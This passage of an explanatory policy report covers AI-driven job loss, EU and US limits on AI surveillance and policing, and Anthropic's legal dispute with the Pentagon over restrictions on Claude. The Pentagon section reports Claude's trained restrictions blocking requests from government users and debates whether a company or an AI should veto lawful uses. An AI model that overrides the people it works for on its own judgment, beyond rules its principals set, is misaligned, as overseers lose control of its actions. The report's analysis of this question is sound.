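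Anthropic sells the technology that would cause the disruption, so it has an interest in which policies governments choose. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of the measures it recommends for now. The taxes that might cost AI companies most appear only at the highest level, where Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. But it says it would pay its share and would support rules to slow displacement at 10% unemployment, as long as they applied to every firm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $350 million to policy research and a fellowship for people early in their careers.

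The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for policy because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. From its November 2026 level of 4.0%, the rate would reach 10% after about 10 million job losses if everyone who lost a job kept looking, but only after about 19 million if half of them gave up. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income, but does not say what level of any of these should prompt action.

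### Limits on surveillance and force

The European Union's AI Act sets the broadest legal limits on AI surveillance of any democracy. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It allows predictions about where crimes will happen, and software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

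The EU AI Act's ban on live identification does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk and allows with approval. Finding protest organisers from recorded footage, as police in China seem to do, may be the most effective use of identification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

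The EU's AI Act does not cover military or national security uses, so a government could get around it by calling mass protests a security threat. Each member state also decides whether regulators can fine its own police. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest that June despite the ban. The Act is harder to undo than a national law because no single country can repeal it, but Hungary's example suggests that a national government can try to ignore it.

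The United States has no comparable federal law. Tokson proposes that judges use the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, to limit AI policing before it becomes widespread. Under this proposal, police could search camera footage after someone reported a crime, but only for places or people clearly connected with that crime, and AI could not generate crime reports by itself. Police robots could never use deadly force to protect themselves, and in most other cases a human would have to direct its use. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police.

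Tokson wants to keep humans in control of force because they hesitate to use it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024, the troops he sent to the National Assembly did not fire on the unarmed staff and politicians who blocked their way. Rules requiring human control could preserve that hesitation, but the U.S. Supreme Court could reject Tokson's reading of the constitution. Even if the Court accepted it, a president who controlled an automated force could disobey the ruling.

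### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can also refuse to let a government use its products for certain purposes. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current rules. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

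In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from government work, or use emergency powers to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

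The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was over who should decide which uses to allow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company whose technology is essential to a mission should not control lawful military uses of it. Thayer filed a brief for the government in the dispute, but the argument has some force, because a company that can refuse a government's unjust orders can also refuse the orders of an elected government it dislikes.

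Courts have reached different conclusions about two government actions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

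On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's political views. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had argued that the two designations rest on different laws, so its loss in one case did not decide the other. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

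The restrictions that started the dispute are weaker than the publicity suggests. Lin found that they exist only in a contract, and that Anthropic can neither see nor stop what the Pentagon does with Claude. The appeals court gave more weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models, which it said had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one.

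This is a serious problem for the hope that AI systems will protect people by refusing unjust orders. Contract terms are easy to break. Trained refusals are harder to get around, but the appeals court accepted them as part of the reason to exclude Claude, and a government can then buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power". One company's refusal protects people only if its competitors also refuse, or if its product is so much better that the government cannot do without it.

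### Acting early or waiting

The case for waiting is that the harm has not appeared on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Governments that act now might train people for the wrong jobs or tax a technology that would have made everyone richer. They also don't know whether they face a temporary shock or a permanent one, and the two require different policies. Tax credits that reward firms for keeping staff could help people through a temporary shock, but in a permanent one they would tie income more closely to jobs that were disappearing.

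The case for acting early rests on the commitment problem. People can bargain for lasting protection while the state still needs their taxes, work and consent, but later they may have nothing to offer in return. *Position* makes this argument for the token tax, though it wrongly lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. It also proposes that governments pass the tax early but delay collecting it until AI profits are very large. AI companies would then have years to lobby for repeal, and would be richest just as collection began.

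Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) says that AI's effects on work were barely on the American policy agenda before 2026, and calls the many proposals that have appeared since "a soup, not a plan". One way to choose among them is to ask what each would cost if mass joblessness never came. Banning armed police robots or facial recognition at protests would cost the economy very little and would also protect people who have jobs. Better employment statistics and a benefits system that can pay millions of new claimants quickly would be useful in any recession. There is little reason to delay any of these measures. The case for waiting is much stronger for a basic income of $4.1 trillion a year, which would be a very expensive mistake if most people still had work.

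A government could pass a law now that would start the large payments automatically if the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs fell far enough and stayed there while the economy grew, so nobody would have to win a vote on them during a crisis. In the United States, though, a later Congress could repeal an ordinary law before the payments began. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo but also much harder to pass, since it normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and its supporters would have to win those votes while most Americans still had jobs.
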